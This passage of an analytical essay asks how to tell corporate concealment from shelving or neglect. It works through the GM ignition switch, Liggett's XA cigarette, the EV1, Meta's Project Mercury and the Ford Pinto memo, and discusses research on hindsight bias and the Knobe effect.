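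| Airbags were failing in Cobalt crashes | An airbag engineer who worked with GM's lawyers | 2007 |
| In several of those crashes the key was not in "Run" | The airbag engineer, a lawyer and an investigator | By 2009 |

Anyone who had put the first three pieces of evidence together in 2005 would have recognised the harm. The engineers who discussed the problem that year knew that the cars stalled but did not realise that a stall disabled the airbags. They thought a driver could still steer a stalled car to the roadside, so they treated the switch as a matter of "customer convenience", in Valukas's words.

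Because of that label, the committees weighed the price of a part against an inconvenience rather than a death. GM's engineers closed their first inquiry in March 2005 because no repair was "an acceptable business case". They also rejected a change to the head of the key that would have greatly reduced accidental shut-offs for less than a dollar a car. The change would have cost about $2 million for the two million or so cars GM later recalled.

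Valukas told the Senate in *Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls* (2014) that the engineers argued about cost because they had not understood that they were dealing with a safety defect, which would mean their calculation left out the deaths. The decision can still look like the amoral calculation that Vaughan rejected as an explanation at NASA, because Gary Altman, the Cobalt's program engineering manager, agreed in a 2013 deposition that GM had made "a business decision not to fix this problem", according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

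His explanation is convincing about the airbags but weaker about stalling. The Center for Auto Safety's *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* (2014) pointed out that a federal court had ruled against GM in 1976 over a fault that made cars stall. One Cobalt manager argued in the first inquiry that losing power steering and brakes was dangerous and that GM should fix the switch whatever it cost. In March 2010 GM recalled Cobalts for an unrelated steering fault and accepted that losing power steering was a safety defect in itself. It still did not reconsider the switch, which caused the loss of power brakes as well as power steering.

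GM's committees made it hard for anyone to correct the mistake. According to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014), Valukas wrote that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number" of committees and that he could not identify a real decision-maker. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, told him about a habit called the "GM nod", in which everyone at a meeting agrees to a plan and leaves with no intention of carrying it out.

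In April 2006 Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer who had approved the original switch, authorised a stiffer replacement but kept the same part number, contrary to GM's normal practice. Investigators later noticed that the airbag failures stopped with newer Cobalts and asked him in 2009 whether the switch had changed. He told them it had not. Valukas called keeping the number a "deliberate decision", but DeGiorgio has said he does not remember making it (Fortune, 2014). Other engineers knew about the change, and one mentioned it in a note in March 2007, where the investigators could have found it.

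People outside GM worked out why the airbags had failed with less evidence than its engineers had. In February 2007 a Wisconsin police officer who had examined a fatal crash wrote that the key seemed to have been in "Accessory" and that this had prevented the airbags from inflating. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion two months later. *The GM switch decision* (2014), a blog post that applies Vaughan's ideas to the case, argues that outsiders could make the connection because they had less evidence to reconcile. GM's engineers had to explain why the switch had apparently never changed, and why almost half the relevant crash recorders showed the key in "Run". That is a fair defence of their confusion, but it hardly explains why they took so long to look for the outsiders' reports.

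### When did neglect become concealment?

In late March 2012, GM engineers visited a scrapyard to look for an electrical fault in crashed Cobalts. One of them noticed how easily a key turned in the ignition, and a colleague got a fish-weighing scale from a bait shop to measure the force. The next day, an electrical engineer told his boss that the ignition switch was probably why the airbags had failed. That same day, the boss told GM's safety lawyer and the senior manager responsible for investigating defects.

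At a meeting on 15 May 2012, a vice president asked for better evidence. The engineers went back to a scrapyard with proper equipment, and on 22 May they confirmed that most of the older cars had switches below GM's specification. The period of neglect therefore ended between late March and 22 May. Late March is a defensible end date because people can believe a finding without being certain of it. After 22 May, the people in charge of the investigation can hardly be described as unaware.

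American law gives a carmaker five working days to report a known safety defect to the road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), but GM took about twenty months. Its staff kept the matter out of the formal recall process and met at long intervals to discuss an affordable repair, the supply of parts and how to answer every question that NHTSA and the press might ask. They intended to recall the cars eventually, but in the meantime drivers did not know to take the extra keys off their key rings.

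GM also gave outsiders a false impression. On 22 October 2012 its representatives, including the safety director, assured NHTSA that the company dealt with safety problems promptly and methodically. In November 2013, two days after the ignition switch had finally entered the formal process, they reported that recall decisions took an average of 13 days from that stage. The decision on the switch took 87 days. Meanwhile, dealers sold about 800 used cars that had the old switch and came with a GM certificate covering the ignition system.

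GM's conduct in 2005 was sharp practice but fell just short of concealment. *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* (Valukas, 2014) describes a notice that GM sent dealers that February, which mentioned a potential "stall" and its cause. When a fuller bulletin replaced it, a senior manager deliberately had the word left out, even though he knew that customers would use it. GM later admitted that the purpose was to avoid NHTSA's attention. The omission also meant that a dealer who searched for "stall" would not have found the bulletin. But the manager does not seem to have known about the airbags, and NHTSA agreed at the time that stalls were not always safety defects, so he apparently did not believe he was hiding a harm.

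DeGiorgio may have wanted to hide his earlier mistake when he approved the stiffer switch in 2006, but neither Valukas nor the prosecutors showed that he understood how that mistake affected the airbags.

In June 2014, before the settlement, General Motors announced that Valukas had found "no conspiracy or cover-up".

Valukas told a House subcommittee the same month that a cover-up would mean someone deliberately hiding what they knew to be safety information, and that he had found no evidence of this (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *The GM Ignition Switch Recall*, 2016). Fifteen months later, GM entered a deferred prosecution agreement on charges of scheming to conceal the defect from NHTSA and wire fraud, and paid $900 million.

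The two accounts differ partly because they addressed different questions. Valukas mainly asked whether anyone had withheld evidence from colleagues, and by 2012 the relevant colleagues had it. The prosecutors asked what the company had withheld from its regulator. Valukas was also not fully independent, since GM's board had hired him and he later represented GM in the settlement. The Center for Auto Safety called his report a "whitewash". GM's admissions were never tested in court, and a company may admit a lot to avoid a trial. But they are dated and specific, and GM had strong reasons to dispute the most damaging ones.

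GM's handling of the switch was therefore neglect until the spring of 2012 and concealment from then until February 2014. As with the heater company's headache letters, the change came when somebody understood the evidence. Others in the company may not understand it until later. In July 2012 a newly hired GM lawyer asked why the company had not recalled the Cobalt. Colleagues replied that the engineers were still working on a solution, and the lawyer concluded that the legal department had done all it could. That lawyer was hardly part of a scheme, even though the company was by then concealing the defect.

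### Does neglect excuse a company?

DW's *GM deal with investigators* (2015) reports 124 deaths linked to the defect. GM had acknowledged fifteen by 2015. Fourteen of those fifteen happened before the concealment began, but the $900 million was for what GM did after the spring of 2012. Congress had set no criminal penalty for reporting a defect late, so the prosecutors needed to show deception. GM paid a civil penalty of $35 million for the late report alone, under an order from NHTSA (2014).

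GM still seems to bear substantial blame for most of the deaths, even though it makes sense to punish lying more severely than confusion. No single engineer in 2005 had all the evidence, and GM was partly responsible for that. A company decides who may label a problem a safety issue, whether the lawyers who see the crashes talk to the engineers who know the parts, and what happens to people who raise an alarm. When poor decisions on these matters delay warnings, managers are responsible for the delay. One GM employee, Steven Oakley, told Valukas's team that he was reluctant to push hard on safety because he believed his predecessor had lost the job for doing so.

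A company's best defence is that every large organisation has to divide its work, and any division loses some information. With hindsight, an investigator can always find a note that somebody should have read, so a missed connection does not prove that the company was culpable. It matters more whether the company had reason to think that information wasn't reaching the people who needed it, and whether it could have fixed this cheaply.

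GM was slow to heed outside warnings and to make a simple check. In 2005 a newspaper columnist mocked its claim that switching off the engine by mistake was not a safety issue, and in 2007 NHTSA asked about the airbag failures. Taking apart an old switch and a new one would have cost almost nothing, but GM's investigators did not do it until a lawyer for a dead woman's family had shown them the difference. NASA had an even clearer warning. When it lost a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003, it had already been told how the decision-making that led to the Challenger loss went wrong. *The Challenger Launch Decision* (University of Chicago Press, 2015) describes a similar process before the Columbia loss.

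Executives who arrange reporting channels so that bad news will not reach them are choosing ignorance, and perhaps wilful blindness, rather than merely being neglectful. Valukas found that for years GM's senior leaders did not know about the ignition switch, but he did not find that they had arranged to be kept unaware.

Fifteen employees lost their jobs after his report. Diana DeGette, a member of the House subcommittee, said a source close to GM had told her that the dismissals made the remaining staff more afraid of losing their own jobs. If so, the dismissals may have made the next defect harder to find, because an employee with one piece of the evidence has less reason to share it. Barra's new programme to reward employees for reporting safety problems addressed that part of the failure better, provided that somebody compared the reports.

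## How to tell from the evidence which of these happened

Investigators could trace General Motors' handling of the ignition switch almost day by day because they had the company's files and could question its staff. Outsiders usually know only that a company did some research and never published it. Many accusations of a cover-up start from that fact, although it is poor evidence of a cover-up on its own.

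Most of what a company learns stays inside it, whatever the results. Researchers change jobs, pilot studies are too small to interest a journal, and managers prefer not to give competitors useful information. Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss a paper in which Facebook employees reported a large fall in hate speech after the company banned several important accounts. Facebook may have tried many measures and published the one that seemed to work, or it may have succeeded the first time. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of a measure that failed. They think the first explanation is more likely, but accept that outsiders cannot tell.

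An observation helps to choose between explanations only if it is much more likely under one than under the others, so silence doesn't help, because it is likely under deliberate suppression, incumbent neglect and the innovator's dilemma.

### Evidence that separates the explanations

Nobody can deliberately conceal a harm or shelve a threat to the business without recognising it, so an investigator should first find out when somebody with authority understood the result. Proof that someone was sent an e-mail about it is weak evidence, since people ignore a lot of e-mail. A reply is better evidence, especially if the sender asked how the result would affect sales. The date matters because silence that began as neglect can become suppression once somebody with authority understands the result, as GM's did in the spring of 2012.

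A record from the time may show that somebody made a decision, and why. Seagate's executives compared sales forecasts, as one would expect of managers trying to serve their best customers. If the heater company's minutes mentioned lost cartridge sales, they would suggest shelving, while a discussion of what a regulator might do with the chemist's report would suggest concealment. The lack of a record is harder to interpret, because neglect leaves none, but people who are hiding something may also avoid writing it down.

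Public statements that contradict private research are strong evidence of concealment if the investigator can connect them to someone who knew they were false, as the courts did with the cigarette executives. Such evidence is less likely when managers have shelved an invention, because they seldom need to lie about it.

Lawyers have ordinary reasons to look at research, such as patent applications and lawsuits, but it is unusual for them to sit in on every laboratory meeting and take away everyone's notes. American courts generally protect confidential communications between a client and a lawyer about legal advice, so a company may send scientific papers through its lawyers in the hope of protecting those too. People do this with papers they expect an opponent to want, which suggests that somebody understood the papers' implications.

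When the case involves an invention, it helps to know how the company treated others who wanted to make it. Managers should be glad to license an invention they think is nearly worthless, because they would be paid for something they do not want, but they will turn down even a good offer if they fear the invention. The investigator learns little if nobody asked for a licence or the only offer was very low.

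One rough test is to look at what competitors with the same knowledge did. If companies with no existing sales to protect also passed over an invention, it was probably not good enough yet. Conner did well with the size of drive that Seagate had shelved, so there was little wrong with the drive. But this comparison works only if the competitors had different interests and were free to act on them. The cigarette makers all had the same product to defend and had agreed not to compete on health, so their shared silence is not evidence that they had nothing to report.

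An investigator can also ask whether the managers would have made the same choice if they had known that everything would become public. Seagate's executives would have, since preferring a $300 million product was not shameful. The heater company could have shelved its wall panel openly, because the patent kept others from making it. But the chief executive would hardly have left "safe for overnight use" on the box if the chemist's report had been about to appear in a newspaper. A choice that makes sense only if nobody finds out suggests concealment. This test can be unfair to managers who thought the public would misunderstand a harmless result, so the investigator also needs evidence of what they feared.

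### Putting numbers on the evidence

An investigator can use Bayes' rule to combine new evidence with what she already believed. She multiplies the initial probability of each explanation by the probability of seeing the evidence if that explanation were true, then scales the results so that they add up to 100%. The figures below are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real ones.

Suppose she knows only that a company had an unwelcome result and nothing came of it. She starts with a 10% chance of concealment, 30% of shelving and 60% of neglect. She then learns that lawyers collected all the notes. She thinks this would happen in half of all cases of concealment, a tenth of cases of shelving and a twentieth of cases of neglect:

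- Concealment: 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.05
- Shelving: 0.30 × 0.1 = 0.03
- Neglect: 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03

These add up to 0.11. Concealment now has a probability of 0.05 ÷ 0.11, or about 45%, and shelving and neglect have about 27% each. Concealment has gone from the least likely explanation to the most likely, but its probability is still slightly below half. The evidence is ten times as likely under concealment as under neglect, but neglect was six times as likely as concealment to begin with, so concealment ends up less than twice as likely as neglect.

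Each row of the next table starts from the same 10%, 30% and 60% and adds one piece of evidence. The middle column gives the assumed probability of that evidence under concealment, shelving and neglect, in that order.

| Evidence | Assumed probability of the evidence | Concealment afterwards | Shelving afterwards | Neglect afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company published nothing | 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 | 11% | 32% | 57% |
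| Nobody can find a record of a decision | 0.6, 0.4, 0.8 | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Lawyers collected all the notes | 0.5, 0.1, 0.05 | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| An executive publicly denied what the research showed | 0.6, 0.1, 0.05 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| The company refused a good offer for a licence | 0.05, 0.6, 0.05 | 2% | 84% | 14% |

Non-publication raises the probability of concealment by only about one percentage point, and no reasonable change to the assumed figures would make it much more useful as evidence.

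A long list of suspicious facts can be much weaker evidence than it seems if they all come from one policy. Suppose the investigator learns that the lawyers also attended the meetings. Lawyers who collect the notes are usually in the room, so this adds very little. If she treated it as independent evidence with the same three probabilities, her estimate of the probability of concealment would rise from 45% to 85%.

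The assumed probabilities also depend on the company. A company that is often sued may have its lawyers collect notes from many harmless projects. If the lawyers would do so in 30% of shelving cases and 20% of neglect cases, the same discovery would raise the probability of concealment to only 19%.

The calculation also leaves out inventions that a company dropped because they did not work, and it treats the three explanations as mutually exclusive, although a company can shelve an invention to conceal a harm.

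### Liggett's XA cigarette

In the 1960s, researchers at the cigarette company Liggett & Myers thought they had found which parts of tobacco smoke cause cancer and how to remove them. They had first had a consulting firm repeat an earlier experiment in which a researcher painted condensed smoke on mice. The firm confirmed the result, and in 1968 Liggett began looking for additives that would make the smoke less harmful. By 1979 the company had declared the work a success. Liggett never put the new cigarette, called XA, on the market, even though, according to Saunders and Levine, its officials believed it would sell.

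James Mold, the assistant research director, gave much of the inside account. He said that after 1975 a lawyer had to attend every meeting about the project, all the paperwork went to the law department, and lawyers collected the notes after each meeting. He said the lawyers eventually stopped the project and ordered him not to publish the results.

The lawyers' behaviour is somewhat weaker evidence here than in the worked example, because cigarette companies had good reason to expect lawsuits. Liggett's public statements are stronger evidence. It had patented the process, and its application described the reduction in cancer in mice. When news reports treated this as an admission that smoking caused cancer, Liggett issued a press release denying that tests on mice could show this about people. By then it had spent about $10 million on research involving mice, partly to develop XA.

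Ordinary cannibalisation does not explain the decision very well, because Liggett was one of the smaller cigarette makers and XA could have taken most of its customers from other companies. Mold said management feared XA would "seriously indict them" for having sold cigarettes without the additives. He also said someone at Philip Morris had told Liggett's president that Philip Morris would "clobber" Liggett for selling such a product.

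To separate the motives, it helps to ask what Liggett would have done if smokers had been certain to learn the truth about ordinary cigarettes. XA would then have been a valuable product, and Liggett would have had little left to admit by selling it. Keeping it off the market made sense mainly while the industry could still deny the harm, so Liggett seems to have shelved XA to help keep that harm concealed.

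This evidence is open to some doubt. Saunders and Levine took these details largely from a complaint that San Francisco filed against the cigarette makers in 1996, so they are one side's allegations. Mold heard the remark about Philip Morris second-hand. Fewer tumours in mice also did not prove that XA would be safer for smokers, and a cautious company might have worried about implying that it was. Saunders and Levine don't mention anyone who asked Liggett for a licence, so the patent is the only evidence that the company kept others from using the process.

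The best explanation is still that the company shelved its invention for the sake of concealment, with a probability of about 80%. If it had merely doubted the invention, it would have had little reason to forbid its scientist to publish.

### General Motors' EV1

General Motors began leasing the EV1, a two-seat electric car, in 1996. It stopped production a few years later, refused to sell the cars to drivers who wanted to keep them, and crushed most of them. Saunders and Levine cite news reports about alternative vehicles, along with "safer" cigarettes, as evidence that companies still suppress technology.

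GM advertised the EV1 and people drove it on public roads, so concealment is easy to rule out. Choosing between cost, weak demand, regulation and cannibalisation is harder, because all four could have contributed.

If cost was the main reason, companies with no petrol cars to protect should also have stayed out of the market, and they mostly did. Newcomers sold very few electric cars until better batteries became available in the following decade. GM also said that the leases did not cover what the cars cost to make.

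GM also said that too few people wanted an EV1. Enthusiasts replied that GM had hardly tried to find customers. The number of leases cannot settle this, because GM decided how many cars to build and where to offer them, and the number cannot show how many people would have paid the full cost of the car.

Regulation explains the timing better. In 1990 California adopted a rule that would have required large carmakers to sell some cars with no exhaust emissions. The carmakers objected, and the state relaxed the rule in stages. GM therefore had reason both to have an electric car ready in case the rule survived and to show that such cars would not sell. Toyota, Honda and Ford made small numbers of electric cars for California in the same period and dropped them too. That suggests a common cause, although these companies also had petrol cars to protect.

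Cannibalisation probably played some part. Electric cars need less servicing and fewer spare parts, and some EV1 drivers would otherwise have leased another GM car. But most American drivers bought from other carmakers, so a successful electric car could have won GM many new customers.

The crushing of the cars is the hardest fact for GM to explain, because turning away drivers who wanted to buy them looks a little like refusing a licence. GM said it could not guarantee parts and repairs. A few used electric cars would hardly have threatened its petrol sales, so cannibalisation doesn't explain the crushing well. But leaving them on the road might have weakened GM's argument to California that nobody wanted electric cars.

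GM did not stop other carmakers from building electric cars. Critics point out that it sold its stake in a venture making advanced electric-car batteries to Texaco, an oil company. If GM sold the stake to keep the batteries from others, the case would be much closer to shelving. But a carmaker giving up on electric cars would also have had little use for a battery business.

GM most likely built the EV1 because of the California rule and stopped because the car cost too much to continue without the rule. There is perhaps a 70% chance that GM would have ended the programme even if it had no petrol sales to protect, and probably no more than a 10% chance that it shelved the technology. If GM simply gave up on a technology that later became important, that was neglect, as when Seagate set aside its small drive.

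### Meta's Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta, then called Facebook, planned an experiment, code-named Mercury, on how its products affect people. The company would ask a random group of users to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others carried on as usual. With help from the survey company Nielsen, the researchers would combine surveys with records of what people did on their phones. Much of what outsiders know about the project comes from *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief by lawyers for school districts that were suing Meta and other social media companies.

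In a pilot study, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). Meta then ended the project and did not publish the result. It said at the time that it did so because bad publicity about the company had influenced the participants' answers. Nick Clegg, a senior executive, asked whether that could really explain the whole effect. Another employee wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison.

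When the brief became public, Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said that the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes" (Insurance Journal, *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege*, 2025). In a fuller explanation quoted by LegalReader, he said that Meta had designed the study to overcome expectation effects, and that it did not continue because the pilot showed it could not.

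Expectation effects are a real problem in this kind of experiment. People always know whether they have given up Facebook, unlike patients in a drug trial, who can take a dummy pill without knowing it. Those who have read that Facebook makes people unhappy may expect to feel better without it, and may report that they do. Meta's explanation is also more credible than many corporate excuses because its employees gave much the same reason in 2020, years before the brief.

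But Meta did not have to stop because of this problem. The researchers could have asked participants beforehand how they expected to feel, then checked whether those who expected no change also improved. The pilot might also have understated the harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that short breaks are a poor test of social media because problems such as depression may build up over years and are unlikely to disappear in a few weeks.

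Meta may also apply a looser standard to good news. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if it would turn up by chance less than 5% of the time, but a Meta study of benefits to well-being used a limit of 10%. In joint research on the 2020 election, votes for Donald Trump fell by 2.6% among people who left the platform. A result like that would turn up by chance 1.5% of the time, or 7.6% after a correction for testing many outcomes, so the researchers did not count it as significant. It would have passed the 10% limit. Such corrections are good practice, so the comparison suggests a double standard but does not prove one.

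Another possible explanation is that Meta prefers to keep all such research private. Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury* reports that a senior Meta analyst told a Tennessee jury that a famous leak had shown him how people could misrepresent the company's studies. If he meant Frances Haugen's 2021 leak, it came too late to explain a decision made in 2020. Meta has also published research on the benefits of Facebook, so it does not keep everything private.

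One of the plaintiffs' best-known pieces of evidence is weaker than it first appears. An employee compared Meta to tobacco companies that knew cigarettes were harmful and kept it to themselves. In the brief's fuller quotation, the employee was asking how it would look if the results were bad, Meta didn't publish them and they leaked. This shows that the employee saw the danger of staying silent, but not why Meta stayed silent.

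The other piece of evidence is Meta's answer to the US Senate in December 2020. Senators had asked whether the company could tell if greater use of its platform among teenage girls had any correlation with signs of depression or anxiety, and Meta answered no. The pilot was about people who stopped using Facebook, not teenage girls in particular, so it does not directly contradict that answer. Other documents the plaintiffs cite are harder to reconcile with it, including one from 2019 recording that young people openly blamed Instagram for their increased anxiety and depression.

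The litigation has produced very large payments but no ruling on why Meta ended Mercury. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million. The judge refused to overturn the verdict (Law360, *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict*), and Meta appealed in July (ABC News, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). A second Los Angeles trial ended during jury selection when Snap, the only company left in the case, also settled (Law360, *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*).

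In August 2026 Meta settled with nearly every state for up to $18 billion, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The deal cut short trials in California and Tennessee. Florida stayed out because its attorney general thought the terms were too weak, and New Mexico had already won its own case, according to AsiaOne's *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). The first school district due for trial had settled earlier, but about 1,200 others still had claims.

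New Mexico's case against Meta comes closest to a finding of concealment. The state argued that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and hidden what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The jury agreed, which led to a $375 million penalty, and in August a judge ordered Meta to pay another $567 million to address the harm. The verdict supports the view that Meta has concealed some things, but it does not explain what happened to a pilot study of people who stopped using Facebook. A separate $25 billion penalty in New Mexico, which Meta says it will appeal, concerns statements about privacy and hate speech.

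Meta made two decisions about Mercury, which should be judged separately. Ending the study was deliberate ignorance if managers feared what the full experiment would show. There is perhaps a 60% chance that they did, because they had a worrying result and an obvious way to improve the test. The chance is no higher because the flaw was real and Meta went on studying teenagers' use of its products. In 2023, for example, it began following 4,000 of them over a school year.

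Keeping the pilot private was concealment only if someone in authority believed the result and withheld it for that reason. The probability of that is about 40%. Clegg's question shows he doubted the official explanation, but he may not have accepted the finding, and companies seldom publish pilots they think have failed. Academic economists had also already published an experiment in which people felt somewhat better after a few weeks without Facebook, so keeping the pilot private would have hidden little. Neglect is very unlikely, because people at Meta discussed the result and decided what to do about it. Both estimates would rise sharply if Meta's files showed that its researchers had proposed a better version of the study and a manager had refused because of what it might find.

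## Why popular accounts treat them as one thing

Meta's two decisions about Mercury need separate judgments, but popular accounts usually make a single judgment about a company. They describe a firm that hid a harm, one that shelved an invention and one that misread its own research all as having "known and buried it". People describe Kodak and its digital camera this way, although Kodak kept investing in digital technology. Part of the reason may be that people read intention into harm, or that old warnings look obvious in hindsight. The surviving documents and histories are also a selective sample, and the word "suppression" covers both hiding something and not using it. The Ford Pinto is a good test of these explanations because anyone can compare the popular story with the memorandum behind it.

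### The memo that priced lives

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small, cheap car, in 1970. Its petrol tank sat between the rear axle and the bumper and could burst if another car hit it from behind. Mark Dowie's *Pinto Madness* (Mother Jones, 1977) made the car notorious. Dowie reported that Ford had crash-tested eleven Pintos before production and that the tank survived in only three, all of which engineers had modified, one with a plastic shield that cost a dollar. He wrote that Ford put off improving the tank for years because an internal analysis valued a human life at $200,000 and found the change unprofitable. He put the number of deaths at 500 to 900.

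The memo was real, and the magazine printed its main figures in Mother Jones' *Benefits and Costs Relating to Fuel Leakage* (1977):

| Item | Number | Value or cost of each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn deaths avoided | 180 | $200,000 | $36.00 million |
| Serious burn injuries avoided | 180 | $67,000 | $12.06 million |
| Burned vehicles avoided | 2,100 | $700 | $1.47 million |
| All benefits | | | $49.53 million |
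| Cars and light trucks to modify | 12.5 million | $11 | $137.5 million |

The heading on these figures refers to a rollover test, but the notorious Pinto fires followed rear-end collisions. The memo also covered vehicles from the whole industry. Its total includes 11 million cars, while Ford was building about half a million Pintos a year. Overlawyered, a blog that criticises excessive litigation, points out in *Posts Tagged ‘Ford Pinto’* that Ford was assessing a proposed regulation with the regulator's own numbers, not estimating what it would owe to crash victims.

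Dowie's article contains much of the evidence for this. He reported that the regulator, NHTSA, had valued a life at $200,725 in 1972, under pressure from the car industry, and that Ford's director of automotive safety attached the memo to a letter to the Department of Transportation. The memo used the 1972 figure, so it cannot have influenced the design of a car that went on sale in 1970. Ford may deserve criticism for using the memo to fight a safety rule, but it presented the memo openly to the regulator. If the other figures stayed the same, the change would have been worth its cost with a life valued at about $690,000. Objecting to the memo's conclusion therefore largely means objecting to the official value of a life.

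Later versions are simpler and less accurate. Dummies, the publisher of beginners' guides, refers to 11 million Pintos and treats the $200,000 as the cost of an out-of-court settlement. In its version, Ford calculated that paying the victims would be cheaper than a recall.

In "The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case" (1991), the law professor Gary Schwartz put the deaths in rear-end Pinto fires at 27, far below 500. A safer tank might not have prevented some of those deaths.

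### What people inside Ford knew

Dennis Gioia became Ford's recall coordinator in 1973 and oversaw about a hundred recall campaigns. In his essay *Pinto Fires and Personal Ethics* (Gioia, 2013; first published in 1992), he describes the file he opened on Pintos that had burned after low-speed collisions. The file held few reports, and they did not point to a cause. Then he saw a burned-out Pinto at a Ford depot and was so disturbed that he put the model forward for a possible recall. Everyone in his department, including Gioia, voted against recalling it.

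They had not heard about the crash tests. When they did, they compared the Pinto with competing small cars, judged it only somewhat worse, and again voted against a recall. Gioia owned a Pinto at the time and sold it to his sister, which suggests he did not think it was a firetrap.

Gioia attributes his votes to what psychologists call scripts, mental routines for handling familiar situations. In his office, a case for recall required frequent reports or a traceable cause. The Pinto had neither at first, so it looked like the hundreds of reports he dismissed. Much as in Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch, people followed normal procedure and missed the danger. Gioia admits that this explanation may sound self-serving. It is also weaker for the second vote, because he writes that by then there was stronger evidence that people would die. He now thinks he should have done everything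 he could to get the cars off the road.

Lee and Ermann (1999), in *Pinto 'madness' as a flawed landmark narrative*, go further than Gioia. They argue that nobody made a "decision" to market an unsafe car and that the Pinto was a routine product of separate parts of the organisation. That seems slightly too strong, because somebody left out the plastic shield after a test showed it worked. But the tests followed a proposed standard that was not yet law, and many people in the industry thought all small cars were dangerous. Whoever left out the shield may have seen doing so as an ordinary saving.

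So the Pinto case involved at least two kinds of failure. The recall office's first vote was neglect. Dowie also reported that Ford officials had denied under oath that the company had crash-tested the car. If the officials knew about the tests, that was concealment, unrelated to the memo. Dowie also hints at shelving by mentioning that Ford owned the patent on a safer tank that sat above the axle. But Ford used that kind of tank in its Capri, and many European and Japanese models had one too.

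Gioia's essay shows how persuasive the popular version is. He had worked at Ford and seen the recall decisions himself, yet he cites Dowie and repeats the claim that the memo helped to justify leaving the tank unchanged before production.

### Reading intention into harm

People often call a harm intentional if somebody foresaw it, even if that person was aiming at something else. Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, tested this on 78 people in a Manhattan park, each of whom read one of two stories. In one, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company that a new programme will increase profits but harm the environment. The chairman replies, "I don't care at all about harming the environment", and says he just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment. The other story is almost identical,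 except that the programme helps the environment and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Only 23% of the others said he had helped it intentionally. Knobe found a similar gap among 42 people who read about a lieutenant sending soldiers up a hill. When the order put the soldiers in the line of fire, 77% called that effect intentional, compared with 30% when it took them out of danger. Across both experiments, people gave the harmful characters an average of 4.8 out of 6 for blame and the helpful ones 1.4 for praise.

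The result has held up well. FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated experiments, lists two successful replications, including a large one with a stronger effect than the original. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, presented the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5% called the harm intentional and 7.5% called the help intentional. The gap was about 11 percentage points wider among managers.

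An Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* ("Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), found no such gap among 416 students. It is a weaker test than the German one because each of its sixteen scenarios had just 26 students, but it suggests the effect may not be universal.

Philosophers disagree about what the experiment shows. Knobe thinks that moral judgment is part of how people ordinarily use the word "intentionally". Others think that people call the harm intentional because denying it would sound like an excuse for the chairman. But in experiments that let people first say he deserves the blame, they still tended to agree that he had harmed the environment intentionally, which counts against that explanation. People may also suspect that a man who hears about a harm and shrugs does not mind it.

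Whichever explanation is right, readers who believe that Ford's managers saw the crash tests and went ahead to save money will probably say that Ford burned people on purpose, which treats a reckless trade-off as a deliberate injury. But Gioia's office, unlike Knobe's chairman, had no clear warning when it first voted. In later experiments with the same stories, people were also more willing to say that the chairman knew about a side effect if it was bad, but there too the vice-president had told him about it. The experiments do not show that people treat a few unexplained reports as a warning.

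### Hindsight

Knowing how a story ended can make a few unexplained reports look like a warning. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of a 1975 paper) describes the original experiment on this. Five groups of twenty students in Jerusalem read a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. One group did not learn the result. The other four each read a different result, only one of which was true. Fischhoff asked all the students how likely each result had been, given the facts in the account.

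Students who did not know the result gave the British a 33.8% chance of victory, while those who read that the British had won gave them 57.2%. False results also raised estimates. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won gave them a 38.4% chance, compared with 21.3% among those who did not know the result. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events, and the estimate rose in every one, by 10.8 percentage points on average. In further experiments, people who knew a result overestimated what they would have known without it, and what other people had known.

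Readers' beliefs about the outcome also affected which facts they thought mattered. One sentence said that British officers had learned caution only after sharp reverses. On a seven-point scale, students who thought the British had won rated its relevance at 5.78, and those who thought the Gurkhas had won rated it at 4.11. Similarly, readers who know about the Pinto lawsuits probably see a report of a burned Pinto as the file that mattered, though in 1973 it was one among many.

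Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures. The original effect was also fairly modest. On average, learning an outcome roughly doubled the odds people gave it. If Gioia could reasonably have seen a 10% chance of a serious defect, doubling the odds would make that 18% in hindsight. Even the largest increase Fischhoff found, a factor of 3.5, would make it only 28%.

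Hindsight is therefore only part of why the defect looks obvious. Dowie's readers also saw the crash tests, the burn injuries and the estimated deaths together in one article, whereas Gioia's office had not seen them together when it first voted. Once a danger looks obvious, readers find neglect hard to believe because they assume somebody must have noticed. They then judge the company as they would Knobe's chairman, and mistake a missed warning for a harm the company chose.

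### Which papers and inventions people hear about

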